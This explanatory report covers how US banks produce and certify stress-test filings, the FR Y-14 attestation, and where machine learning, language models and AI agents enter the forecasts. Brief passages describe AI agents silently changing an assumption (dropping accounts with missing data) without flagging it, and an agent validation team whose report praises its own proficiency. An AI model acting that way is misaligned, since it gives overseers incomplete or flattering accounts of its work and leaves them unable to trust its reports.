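# Senior-officer certification of AI-generated financial forecasts and stress tests

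## What is submitted to regulators, and who signs it?

Banks and insurers send their regulators projections of their future income, losses and capital. For some of these reports, a senior officer, usually the chief financial officer, must also sign a statement about the submission, called a certification. Models have long produced most of the numbers, and firms now use machine learning and generative AI for more of the work behind them. The officer who signs is therefore accountable for figures they did not calculate and may not be able to reproduce.

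How much such a signature can establish depends on what the report contains. The annual stress-test filing of large US banks is a good example because the blank forms, deadlines and rules are public, though the completed forms are not.

### Forecasts and stress tests

A financial forecast estimates what a firm will earn, lose and own over a coming period, assuming the economy does roughly what people expect. A stress test uses many of the same methods but starts from a severe economic scenario set in advance. The firm or its supervisor then estimates how that scenario would affect income, losses and capital.

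The Code of Federal Regulations' *Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Certain U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2014) gives a similar legal definition for large US bank holding companies, and requires the projection to cover at least nine consecutive quarters. Banks work through at least two scenarios. The baseline follows the consensus view of the economy, so a projection under it is close to an ordinary forecast. The severely adverse scenario is much worse. For 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026), which supervises these companies, chose a global recession in which US unemployment climbs nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. It also warned against reading the scenarios as predictions. If the recession never comes, there is no outcome to check the projection against.

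The most important result is capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides CET1 capital (mostly common shares and retained profits) by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

Take an invented bank with $12bn of CET1 capital and $100bn of risk-weighted assets. Its ratio is 12%. Under the severe scenario it earns $3bn before losses and loses $4bn. Ignoring tax, dividends and any change in assets, its capital ends at 12 + 3 − 4 = $11bn, and its ratio at 11%. (Leaving out dividends is less of a simplification than it looks, because in this test banks must assume that they pay none on their common stock.)

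A bank's ratio can fall lower during the test than it is at the end. If the bank earns the $3bn evenly over nine quarters but takes all $4bn of losses in the first four, it will have earned only $1.33bn by the end of the fourth quarter, and its ratio will be about 9.3%. The ratio then climbs back to 11% by the end of the ninth. Banks must make their estimates quarter by quarter, and the summary they publish must give the first, lowest and last ratios.

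### The supervisor's test and the bank's own

A bank's accounts show what it held on a past date, and a bank that looked sound then may not survive the next recession. US supervisors began to test for this in June 2009, during the last big recession, when the Federal Reserve examined whether large domestic banks had enough capital to keep lending through an economy worse than anyone then expected. It followed up in 2011 with a review of the banks' own capital planning, and that autumn it introduced the forms that banks still fill in, according to *FR Y-14A Capital Assessments and Stress Testing*, the Federal Reserve Board's description of the annual form. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires two separate tests.

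The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data from the banks in the supervisory test, while each bank runs its own models in the company-run test. Both tests use the Federal Reserve's scenarios, though a bank may add others. The Federal Reserve said in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which proposed changes to the system, that the company-run test gives supervisors forward-looking information about the bank and a better view of what could go wrong, and helps the bank get better at judging its own capital needs.

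Which tests a bank faces depends on its category, which follows mainly from its size.

| Category | Which firms | Supervisory test | Company-run test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US banks of global systemic importance | Every year | Every year |
| II | $700bn or more in assets, or $75bn in cross-border activity | Every year | Every year |
| III | $250bn or more in assets, or $75bn in certain other risk measures | Every year | Even-numbered years |
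| IV | Other firms with $100bn or more in assets | Generally every other year | Not required |

Only the supervisory test sets a capital requirement. Since 2020 each large bank has had a stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that it must hold on top of the regulatory minimum. The formula is

stress capital buffer = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio projected in the supervisory test) + (four quarters of planned common dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets),

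with a floor of 2.5%. Suppose the Federal Reserve's models put the low point of the invented bank at 9%, where the bank's own models gave 9.3%, and suppose the bank plans to pay $0.5bn in dividends over the four quarters. Its buffer is 3% + 0.5% = 3.5%. Add the basic CET1 minimum of 4.5% and the bank needs a ratio of 8%, more if it is one of the systemically important firms. A bank that drops below its minimum plus its buffers faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, as the Federal Reserve Board (2020) explained when it replaced the old flat 2.5% buffer with this one.

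The 9.3% is not in the formula, so a bank that projects its own losses badly does not change its buffer by doing so. The projection still matters because the bank's directors and senior managers must consider the results in the capital plan and when they judge the bank's exposures. Supervisors also use the results to assess whether the bank understands its own risks.

The link between stress test results and buffer requirements is in flux. In the introduction to its 2026 results, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) cites an April 2025 proposal to average two years of supervisory results, which would make buffers less volatile. In February 2026 the Board froze existing buffers until 2027 to give itself time to correct its models in response to public comments. The 2026 test therefore did not change any bank's buffer.

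### The FR Y-14 reports and their calendar

Holding companies with $100bn or more in total assets, including the US holding companies of foreign banks, must file the FR Y-14, a family of forms that supplies the data for both tests. The Federal Reserve Board's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports* reports 35 filers and is the source for the contents and dates below.

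| Report | What the bank sends | Frequency | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14A | Projected balance sheet, income, losses and capital under each scenario, with some current figures and a description of the methods | Yearly, with data as of 31 December | 5 April |
| FR Y-14Q | Positions and exposures: loans, securities, trading assets, sources of revenue | Quarterly | 52 days after the December quarter-end, 47 days after the others |
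| FR Y-14M | Mortgages and home-equity loans one by one, and credit-card accounts | Monthly | 30th of the following month |

Category IV banks don't have to run the company-run stress test, but they still file the FR Y-14A because it also supports the capital plan that all these companies must submit. Firms report projections on the form under the Federal Reserve's scenarios and, if they have them, their own. They must also submit a written explanation of how they arrived at the projections, which people or software may write.

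The Federal Reserve must give banks the scenarios by 15 February, and the finished projections are due on 5 April, about seven weeks later. Banks with large trading books may not learn the date and details of the additional market shock they must apply until 1 March. In practice, banks can have more time. In 2026 the Federal Reserve settled the main scenarios on 4 February, and they differed little from a draft it had published the previous October. Even so, everything from the first model run to the signature must be done within weeks. The Federal Reserve publishes its own results in June, and each bank that ran a company test publishes a summary within 15 days after that.

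The 31 December date comes from the regulation as it stood in July 2026, and it may not last. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to move the data date for both tests back by a quarter, to 30 September, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reported. Trade groups asked it to keep the year-end date. Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter Stress Test NPR* (2026), warned of more volatile projections and of significant operational difficulties for the banks. (SIFMA is a trade association for securities firms and banks.)

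At the end of September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised a package of stress-test changes. The headline of its announcement mentions transparency, public accountability and less volatile capital requirements, but not the data date, so it does not show whether the Board adopted the 2025 proposal to move that date. The Federal Reserve Board's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May 2026 notice that renewed the FR Y-14 forms for three years, set 31 December 2026 as the first data date for most of its revisions. This is only weak evidence against the move, because the notice completed a consultation from 2024, before the proposal was made. A bank preparing its 2027 filing has to take the date from the text of the final rule.

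The Federal Reserve releases none of the data it receives on the forms and generally treats them as confidential. The public gets only summaries, which give a general description of the methods, total losses and revenue over the horizon, loan losses by type of loan, and the capital ratios. Only the bank's own staff and its supervisors can go through its FR Y-14A line by line to look for mistakes; outside analysts and journalists cannot.

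### Actual data and projected data

The forms contain actual data and projected data, and almost everything about certification depends on the difference. Actual data describe the firm's position on a past date, such as the unpaid balance of a mortgage on 31 December. Projected data estimate future figures under a scenario, such as how much the firm would lose on that mortgage over nine quarters if unemployment reached 10%.

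A reviewer can check the mortgage balance against the loan file. If the form shows $310,000 and the file shows $301,000, the form was wrong when the officer signed it. There is no such file for the projected loss. A reviewer can check that the right balance went into the model and that the arithmetic holds, and can ask whether the result looks reasonable next to past recessions, but these checks can't establish that the projection is correct in the way the loan file can for the balance. Two competent teams with the same data and the same scenario can project different losses, as the bank and the Federal Reserve did in the example above.

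Actual data and projections are not entirely separate, because actual data also contain judgement. For example, a bank reports an allowance for future loan losses in its accounts, but that figure is an estimate. The FR Y-14A also includes both actual data and projections on one form. The invented bank's starting ratio of 12% is actual data, while the 9.3% and the 11% are projections.

The effect of an error also depends on the kind of number it affects. The Federal Reserve feeds the loan and position data from the FR Y-14Q and FR Y-14M into its own models, so a wrong balance can affect the bank's capital requirement. A wrong projection distorts the bank's planning and the supervisor's opinion of that planning. It therefore matters a great deal whether an officer who signs for "the report" is certifying that the data are accurate, that the bank followed its process, or that the forecast is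 sound.

### Models and AI

In a bank, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate. A simple one might be an equation that links credit-card losses to the unemployment rate. In machine learning, a computer works out the relationship from past data, with much less guidance from an analyst about its form. The two kinds of model overlap, since even the simple equation gets its coefficients from data. But a machine-learning model can have thousands of parameters where the equation has three, and nobody can understand it by reading it the way they can the equation.

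Generative AI produces text, code or other content in response to instructions. Large language models are the most familiar kind. An AI agent is a generative AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might pull loan data from a database, run a loss model on the data and draft a note about the result.

### The people behind the filing

US stress-test rules assign most duties to groups. Senior management must set up the controls, oversight and documentation for the test, including a process for validating and updating the bank's methods. The board of directors or one of its committees must review and approve the policies and procedures at least once in each year the bank runs a test. Directors also receive a summary of the results, but these provisions do not require them to approve the projections.

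Job titles vary between banks, but the division of labour is fairly standard. The chief financial officer runs the accounts, the budget and the regulatory reports. The chief risk officer heads the department that measures what the bank could lose and often looks after many of the stress-test models. Each model has an owner, a manager who answers for its design, use and performance.

A validator, who must not have helped build the model, then tests its design, data and results. Supervisors' guidance on model risk (the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or wrongly used) relies heavily on that independence. Internal auditors later check whether the owners and validators did what the bank's policies require, and report to the board of directors. They do not normally rebuild the forecast.

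One person signs for the work of all these people. This signature is called an attestation on the US stress-test forms, and not every filer has to give one. In its paperwork estimate, the Federal Reserve Board counts eight firms with a continuing attestation duty and allows 2,560 hours a year for each, nearly twice the 1,373 hours it allows for filling in the FR Y-14A. By that count, 27 of the 35 filers submit their reports without an attestation.

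## Which parts of a forecast or stress test does AI produce?

AI can do some of the work at every stage of a stress test, from inventing a scenario to drafting the explanation submitted with the numbers. It is less clear how much of that work banks give to AI. Surveys show that most banks use AI somewhere, but the surveys below do not count how many figures in a regulatory filing came from it.

### From the scenario to the loan file

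The invented bank's own test starts with the Federal Reserve's ready-made scenarios, so AI can only add detail to them. If the bank lends to office landlords in Denver, it needs a path for rents there as well as the national path for commercial property prices. A statistical or machine-learning model can estimate the local figures from the national ones.

AI can contribute more to the scenarios that a bank writes for itself. A risk manager might ask a large language model to describe a recession in which a big payment processor fails, with matching figures for growth and interest rates. The same tool could help with a reverse stress test, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes as starting from the institution's failure and working backward to the conditions that would cause it. A language model can list fifty possible causes in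 a minute, but someone then has to decide which ones are worth modeling.

Next the bank prepares its data. Staff pull loan records from several systems, match the totals to the accounts and deal with the gaps. Machine learning can flag unusual records, such as a mortgage eight times the value of the house. An AI agent can write the database queries, run them and fix the ones that fail. This saves a lot of dull work, but some gaps in the data can be handled in more than one way. If 5% of card accounts have no credit score, the bank can leave them out, fill in an average score or find the real ones, and each choice can lead to a different projected loss.

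### Loss models

Losses on loans usually come from a formula with three parts:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower stops paying. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank never gets back, and exposure at default (EAD) is what the borrower owes when they default. For a credit card, the exposure is often more than today's balance because borrowers in financial trouble tend to use up their limit. The formula does not cover traded securities, which the bank reprices under the scenario.

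Suppose the bank's exposure on credit cards is $10bn, the probability of default over the nine quarters is 10%, and the bank fails to recover 80% of what defaulting customers owe. The expected loss is 10 × 0.10 × 0.80 = $0.8bn, a fifth of the $4bn that the bank loses in total. In practice the bank does this for every loan, or every group of similar loans, in every quarter, and adds up the results:

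total loss = Σᵢ Σₜ PD(i,t) × LGD(i,t) × EAD(i,t)

PD(i,t) is the chance, as seen from the start of the test, that loan i defaults in quarter t.

Machine learning can estimate any of the three parts, but the probability of default is the most natural place for it. A traditional model first gives each borrower a score s, and then turns the score into a probability:

PD = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In a traditional regression, s is a weighted sum of variables that an analyst picks, for example a + b × unemployment + c × share of the card limit in use. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, instead combines the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is unemployment above 8%? does the customer use more than 90% of the limit?), and the computer fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees can capture combinations that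 an analyst might not think to include, such as unemployment doing far more harm to customers who are already near their limit. But a tree's output stops changing once a variable passes the last threshold, which is a weakness when a scenario is worse than anything in the data.

A small change in the score affects the bank's final capital ratio. Raising s from −2.2 to −2.0 raises the probability of default from about 10% to about 12%. The card loss then rises from $0.8bn to $0.96bn, and the bank's final CET1 ratio falls from 11% to 10.84%. The rest of the calculation is the same whichever kind of model supplied the 12%, so nobody can tell from the ratio whether machine learning was involved.

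The amount of data can also mislead. A bank may have records of ten million card accounts but only two or three recessions. A model trained on these records learns a lot about which customers are riskier, but much less about how 10% unemployment would affect all of them.

### Revenue, capital and the write-up

The bank must also project the $3bn it earns before losses, which is interest on loans plus fees, minus interest on deposits and costs. Machine learning could forecast, for example, how quickly depositors move their money when rates change. But the data are often quarterly, so twenty years gives only 80 observations. A method with thousands of parameters can easily fit the noise in such a short series, and a plain regression may well do better.

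Ordinary software should add up the losses and revenues and apply the tax and capital rules. These steps have to work the same way every time, and a language model that did the sums itself would only add a source of error. An agent could still run the programs in the right order and look for the cause when two totals differ.

Managers then apply overlays, which are adjustments they make to a model's output using their judgement. For example, a model that learned from data before remote working became common may understate losses on offices, so the managers add $200m. A language model can look for comparable episodes and draft the case for the adjustment. If it also suggests the $200m, the projection includes an AI-generated number that didn't come from a loss model.

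Generative AI is probably easiest to use for the written explanation, because the raw material already exists as code, test results and last year's document. But last year's document describes last year's model, so a fluent new draft can carry over a method that the bank has since dropped.

### What banks say they use

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) breaks down firms' uses of AI by type of model. The Bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and 118 firms answered, 50 of them UK banks. Three-quarters of the firms were already using AI. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses, well ahead of any other type of model. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17%, and firms rated 71% of those uses as low in importance to the business.

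The survey groups uses into broad areas such as risk and compliance, so its results do not separate out stress-test models. The closest figure is the further 32% of firms that expected to use AI for regulatory compliance and reporting within three years, but that category covers much more than stress tests.

The regulators repeated the survey in 2026, and the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, but most of the detailed findings are based on the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Participation was voluntary, as Whittaker noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

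Generative AI had become the largest category, at 56% of reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. The rise from 17% is hard to interpret because the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and ten firms reported 43% of all the systems. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still make and carry out, and only 2% (about two firms) reported agents with broad autonomy.

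Surveys with a commercial sponsor report wider use of AI. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a poll of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. All but one of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, 82% used generative AI for decision-making, and 41% used agents. But deciding whether to lend to someone is a different task from projecting losses for a supervisor. A broader Cambridge study drew on 628 institutions, vendors and regulators and found 81% adoption across the industry, according to Prabhudesai's *FinTech firms lead as AI becomes mainstream in finance* (2026). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a large gap between early experiments and use across a whole institution.

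The most direct evidence about regulatory submissions suggests that some banks keep AI out of the models behind them. Moody's, which sells risk-management services to banks, published findings from 2026 research with the trade publication Risk.net. In them, Krishan Kumar Sharma, who leads model risk management at Citigroup, says that many institutions are writing special policies for AI, and he lists a ban on using it for models that feed regulatory submissions or business decisions as one such policy. He doesn't say how many banks have that ban. It may also be narrower than it sounds, since a bank could ban machine learning from its loss models and still let analysts use a coding assistant to write them.

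A written ban is only weak evidence of what staff do. In the FT Longitude poll, 92% of respondents said that at least one large language model at their bank had been developed or was running outside formal governance.

None of these sources documents a submitted stress test produced mainly by generative AI. The filings are confidential, so outsiders probably would not know if one existed.

### Language models that write scenarios

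Research gives more detail on what the tools do, though mostly outside banks. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had language models write recession scenarios for the G7 countries. The current version of the study uses August 2026 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024.

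Each model received 30 storylines for each of the seven countries. Each storyline came in four versions, with and without figures from similar countries and with and without recent news headlines, making 840 scenarios per run. Each prompt also gave a range for the depth of the recession. The model had to return figures for growth, inflation and the policy interest rate, with its reasons. Soleimani then compared each scenario with a baseline (for growth and inflation, the International Monetary Fund's forecast) and translated the scenario into losses on two simple portfolios. The main one held 60% US shares, 30% Treasury bonds and 10% gold.

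On average, GPT-5.6-luna put growth 3.85 percentage points below the IMF's forecast, but it largely copied that severity from the prompts. The prompts suggested a range for each of three levels of severity, and the model's average at each level was within 0.2 points of the middle of the range, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the recessions became 1.6 points milder.

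Whoever sets the range for the model's scenario decides how bad the recession will be. This does little harm in a test where the Federal Reserve sets the severity anyway, but it matters a good deal in a scenario the bank designs itself. A bank that described the result as the model's independent view would mislead its supervisor, and perhaps itself.

The differences between countries were also misleading. The model had Italy's economy shrinking by about 3% and the US economy by only 2%, yet Italy had the smallest shock in the summary table, 3.51 points, and the United States the largest, 4.10. The shocks were measured against IMF forecasts, and the IMF had expected very little growth in Italy. The model produced fairly similar recessions for every country, but a reader of the table could easily conclude that the US was more vulnerable in the model's scenario.

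Soleimani repeated the whole GPT run with identical settings, and only 53.9% of the growth figures were the same. The average difference was under 0.2 points, but the largest gaps were 1.3 points for growth, 2.6 for inflation and 3.8 for interest rates. The averages across all scenarios barely changed. A standard measure of severe portfolio losses was 4.058 times its historical level in one run and 4.064 times in the other. A bank that used the average of several hundred scenarios could reproduce its result closely, but one that built a submission around a single scenario might never get that scenario again.

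Each model had to state both the level of a variable and its change from the baseline. In 90% of Llama's scenarios, the two did not match.

The study provides little evidence about how large a bank's losses would be. Its portfolios contain no loans, and the size of the losses depends on an assumption that share prices fall 3.5% for each point of lost growth. Soleimani tried to estimate that link from 43 quarters of US data and got the wrong sign. Economists also did not judge whether the scenarios were realistic. These limitations don't affect the findings about copied severity and repeat runs, which come directly from the numbers the models generated.

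Soleimani also cites earlier work on numerical forecasting. In a study by Moffo, gradient-boosted trees outperformed linear models in the context of the Federal Reserve's capital review, though their results were harder to explain in words. Other researchers found that ChatGPT could use news headlines to improve short-term forecasts of share returns, which is a very different task from projecting loan losses over nine quarters. Language models are also hard to test on past events. If a model's training data includes thousands of articles about the 2008 crisis, a good "forecast" of that crisis is little evidence that the model can predict a new one.

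### Agents that build and check models

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes two teams of AI agents, one that builds a model and one that checks it. The checking team has separate tasks for comparing the documentation with the organisation's modelling guide, rerunning the model to replicate its results, ranking the ten inputs that contribute most, and analysing the outcomes. These tasks cover a fair part of what a human validator does.

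A sample report from the checking team concludes that the checking agents "have demonstrated proficiency in their tasks". That conclusion is about the agents and gives a bank very little basis for deciding whether to rely on the model.

There is also little evidence on performance. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that the earlier study compared its building team with entries from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and with software that picks models automatically, but never compared its checking team with a fixed set of automated tests. This matters because banks often tidy up their records and automate their routine tests when they bring in an agent. If they then compare the new process with the old manual one, the agent gets credit for all of the improvement. It can also get credit for repeating a discrepancy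 that the routine tests had already reported.

### How each technique goes wrong

**Unstable estimates** are mainly a machine-learning problem. Retraining a boosted model on slightly different data, or changing only its random starting point, may produce a model that is just as accurate on past loans but gives different results in a severe scenario. In the card example, the step from 10% to 12% cost $160m, and the estimates from two equally accurate versions of a model could differ by that much.

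**Invented figures and sources** come from language models. A draft of the written explanation might justify an overlay with a 2009 loss rate that appears nowhere in the bank's records, or cite a paper that doesn't exist. Anyone who looks up the source can catch the error quickly, but the invented sentence reads just like the accurate ones around it, so nothing prompts anyone to look.

**A silently changed assumption** is harder to find, and agents make it more likely because they fix problems as they go. Suppose an agent handles the missing credit scores by dropping those accounts, which hold 5% of the card exposure. The exposure falls from $10bn to $9.5bn and the loss from $0.8bn to $0.76bn. The program runs without an error message and the total looks reasonable, but it leaves out $40m of losses, or more if customers without a score default more often than others. People make this kind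 of mistake too. An early version of Soleimani's system cut off shocks at zero, which discarded every scenario with falling inflation or lower interest rates.

**Results that differ between runs** are partly outside the bank's control. With traditional software, a bank can usually fix the random seed and get the same answer, but the OpenAI model in Soleimani's study doesn't offer a fully repeatable setting. With an agent, differences can build up because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of coming out the same, the whole run has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰).

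**A vendor update** can change a tool while the bank is using it. The bank may test a language model in January and run it for the filing in March, after the supplier has altered it. The bank's change log won't record the update because the bank's own code hasn't changed. UK firms are quite exposed to this, since outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important in the 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, only 24% did for suppliers' systems. Monitoring might reveal an update afterwards, but just 19% of the banks in the FT Longitude poll tracked changes in their models' behaviour in real time.

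## What does the signing officer certify?

On the FR Y-14 forms used for US stress tests, the chief financial officer (CFO) attests that the bank's actual data are materially correct and that its controls over those data are effective. For the projections, the CFO attests only that the bank made reasonable, good-faith efforts to follow the reporting instructions, not that the projections are correct. Some other certifications cover forecasts more fully, partly because accounting rules make certain forecasts part of a company's accounts.

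### The FR Y-14 attestation, clause by clause

The certification requirement applies to banks in LISCC, the Federal Reserve's supervision programme for the largest and most complex firms. Since 2021 these have been the Category I banks. The CFO, or an equivalent officer, signs a cover page that the bank submits with the report. The clauses below follow the Federal Reserve's *OMB Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing information collection*, with the changes the Board made before adopting them in 2016.

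| What the officer attests | Actual data | Projected data |
|---|---|---|
| The bank made good-faith, reasonable efforts to follow the reporting instructions | Yes | Yes |
| The figures are materially correct, to the best of the officer's knowledge | Yes | No |
| Senior management is responsible for the internal controls over the reporting | Yes | No |
| Those controls are effective, internal audit or compliance staff audit them every year, and management assesses them regularly | Yes | No |
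| The bank will promptly report material errors, and material weaknesses in the controls | Yes | Unclear |

The CFO attests that the report follows the FR Y-14 instructions, which define what belongs on each line and tell banks to apply US accounting rules. The Federal Reserve set out its expectations about projection methods separately, in the guidance for its yearly capital review, and left that guidance out of the attestation. Suppose the invented bank projects its card losses with a model trained only on years of growth. Its CFO can probably still sign truthfully if the bank puts the result on the right line under the right scenario.

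The clause still constrains projections. The instructions also require banks to keep records that allow the reports to present fairly their financial condition and their performance under stress. A projection that a bank's own staff believed was wrong would hardly meet that standard. The 2015 proposal also added a list of required supporting documents, including an inventory of models, a map showing which method feeds which line, and the validation reports. Under that list, a bank that left a machine-learning model off its inventory would break the instructions even if the model was excellent.

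For actual data, the officer attests to the figures themselves. "Materially" allows for small errors, and "to the best of my knowledge" allows for errors the officer didn't know about. The clauses on controls partly offset the second allowance. Controls are the procedures a firm uses to prevent and catch mistakes, such as matching the loan file to the accounts every month. An officer may not know that a mortgage balance is wrong, but can still be wrong to attest that the controls work.

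The Federal Reserve considers controls effective if they give reasonable assurance that the figures are accurate. It took this idea from COSO, a group of US accounting and audit associations that publishes a widely used framework. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's controls to cover its whole capital planning process, including the models that estimate losses and revenue, but the CFO attests only to the controls over actual data. Weak controls over loss models may therefore fall short of the Federal Reserve's expectations without making the CFO's statement false.

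It is less clear whether the promise to report errors covers projections. The 2015 proposal puts it at the end of the clauses on actual data, but the Federal Reserve's *Text for FR Y-14A/Q/M General Reporting Instructions* applies it to material errors or omissions in "the data submitted", with no exception for projections. A cautious bank would report a serious error in a projection as well.

A bank that files all three reports makes 17 submissions a year. Under the 2016 arrangements, the officer attests with the monthly and quarterly filings that the data are correct and that the instructions were followed. Once a year, the officer also attests to the controls behind all the filings. The bank sends the signed page to the Federal Reserve electronically and keeps a copy.

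### When a false statement is a crime

By signing, the officer acknowledges that knowingly and willfully misstating or omitting a material fact can lead to sanctions under two criminal statutes, sections 1001 and 1007 of title 18 of the US Code. Section 1001 covers false statements to the federal government and carries up to five years in prison. Section 1007 covers false statements meant to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and carries up to 30 years. To use section 1007, a prosecutor would have to connect a report sent to the Federal Reserve with the FDIC.

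Under both the attestation and the statutes, the officer's responsibility depends largely on what they knew. Someone who signs for a wrong figure in good faith has not committed the crime the form warns about. But US courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. An officer who tells staff to hold the validation report until after the filing date is therefore in a much worse position than one who read the report and misunderstood it.

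Good faith also matters when the instructions are ambiguous. The Federal Reserve said in connection with the 2015 proposal that it would not expect to penalise a bank for incorrect reporting if the bank had a timely process for submitting questions, followed it, and interpreted the instructions reasonably while it waited for an answer. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Board wrote that 89 questions about FR Y-14 reporting had been outstanding and that it had since answered 76. Banks that receive no answer should report according to their best understanding.

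### The bank decides what is material

The Federal Reserve does not set a minimum size for a material error. Each bank must have its own materiality policy, which must account for how an error or omission would affect the bank's projected capital ratios under stress. The policy must also allow for circumstances that make a small error serious, such as a repeat of an earlier mistake or a capital ratio close to the regulatory minimum. An error can also be material if a knowledgeable person who learned of it would think less of the bank's controls.

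Suppose a faulty data feed leaves out 5% of the invented bank's card exposure. The projected loss would be $40m too low, as in the earlier card example, and the final CET1 ratio would be 0.04 percentage points too high. That may not matter for a bank whose ratio never drops below 9%, but if the true low point is 4.48%, the forecast would show 4.52% and hide a breach of the 4.5% minimum.

This test makes the certification depend partly on the projections, even though it doesn't otherwise cover their accuracy. The bank judges an error in its actual data partly by running the data through its loss models, so an unreliable model can lead it to misjudge whether the error is material. In the earlier card example, switching between two equally accurate versions of a machine-learning model could move the ratio by 0.16 points, four times the effect of the faulty feed. To measure the error's effect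 properly, the bank has to run the same version of the model on the wrong and corrected data, and change nothing else.

The drawback of letting the bank set the threshold is that the people who would have to report errors also decide which errors are large enough to report. When trade groups asked for a definition, the Board replied that it couldn't feasibly set one for each firm. That is fair, because a $40m error matters more at some banks than at others. But the Board could have set a common backstop, such as a fixed change in the projected CET1 ratio.

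### Why the attestation leaves out the forecast

The Federal Reserve first proposed an attestation in July 2012, as part of a package of changes that drew eight comment letters. Commenters argued that the forms were too new and changed too often for anyone to attest to them, and that the Federal Reserve was slow to answer questions about how to fill them in. They also questioned whether an attestation suited projected figures, and whether the chief risk officer (CRO) was the right person to give one. The Federal Reserve then adopted other parts of the package without the attestation.

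The Federal Reserve revived the proposal in September 2015. It explained that banks generally followed the instructions, but that it had found material inaccuracies in earlier stress-test submissions (Federal Reserve, 2015). Inaccurate reports suggested weak controls, and a bank with weak controls could not rely much on its own capital plan either. The Board now considered the forms settled enough to proceed, since banks had been completing them for more than two years.

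The Board accepted the 2012 objection as it applied to projections. It reasoned that projections are estimates of future values under stress, so a bank would not have to attest to their accuracy. This makes sense up to a point, because nobody, including the signing officer, can know that a projection is accurate.

Without asking the CFO to vouch for the projections' accuracy, the Board could still have asked for a statement that independent staff had validated every important model, for instance, or that the CFO had reviewed the main assumptions and thought them reasonable. A reviewer could check both statements on the day of signing. In the attestation the Board chose, the CFO states that the actual data are correct, but states only that the projections followed the instructions.

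The CFO signs because the attestation is about data and controls. The Federal Reserve reasoned that the CFO has the main business-line responsibility for internal controls, while the CRO, by industry convention, does not. The CRO often oversees the stress-test models and would have been the more natural choice if the attestation had been about the soundness of the forecast.

### What banks asked for in 2015

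The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2016) describes two letters from trade groups about the new proposal, one from the Financial Services Roundtable and one sent jointly by The Clearing House and three other associations. The groups mainly objected to the start date of 30 June 2016, which they thought left too little time. The two objections from 2012 about the nature of forecasts were no longer central.

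Banks already had controls over their financial accounts, but the FR Y-14 is far more detailed. Accounts can show one figure for all mortgages, whereas the FR Y-14M lists each loan. One of the letters cited a large consulting firm's estimate that a company would need 15 months to set up the necessary controls. The letters also included a proposal for a phase-in ending in April 2018.

The Board agreed to phase in the requirement but completed the phase-in a few months earlier. For reports dated 31 December 2016, officers attested only to the controls over those reports. Starting with reports dated 31 January 2017, they attested that the reports followed the instructions and that the data were materially correct, and they took on the duty to report errors. Since 31 December 2017, the yearly statement on controls has covered filings made throughout the year.

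The Federal Reserve Board also revised the attestation in response to comments. It added the good-faith language to the form. It asked for the attestation on controls only once a year, after a commenter objected that banks couldn't reassess their controls for every monthly filing. A commenter also pointed out that senior managers share responsibility for controls, so the CFO could not honestly claim it alone. The Board changed the text so that the CFO attests that senior management is responsible.

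The Board had chosen the CFO for having the main responsibility for controls, but with that last change it accepted that the responsibility was shared. The signature still gives the supervisor one person to question, though it gives less support to the idea that this person answers for everything behind the numbers.

### Cost and current status

In 2016 the Federal Reserve estimated that each attesting firm (nine, judging by its totals) would spend 4,800 hours setting up the attestation and 2,560 hours a year on audit and review. The Board's 2026 estimate used the same yearly figure, for a total of 20,480 hours across eight firms. At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by the Board's overall cost figure for the FR Y-14, the yearly work would cost each firm roughly $185,000, which is a small sum for a bank of this size.

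Certification may well take more work than the Board estimates. A commenter argued in one of the 2015 letters that the Board's estimates for the forms as a whole were far below what a sample of banks had reported. The Board kept its numbers because the letter did not break the banks' figures down by schedule. The certification estimate hasn't changed in ten years, so it is better evidence that the duty still exists than of how much work it takes.

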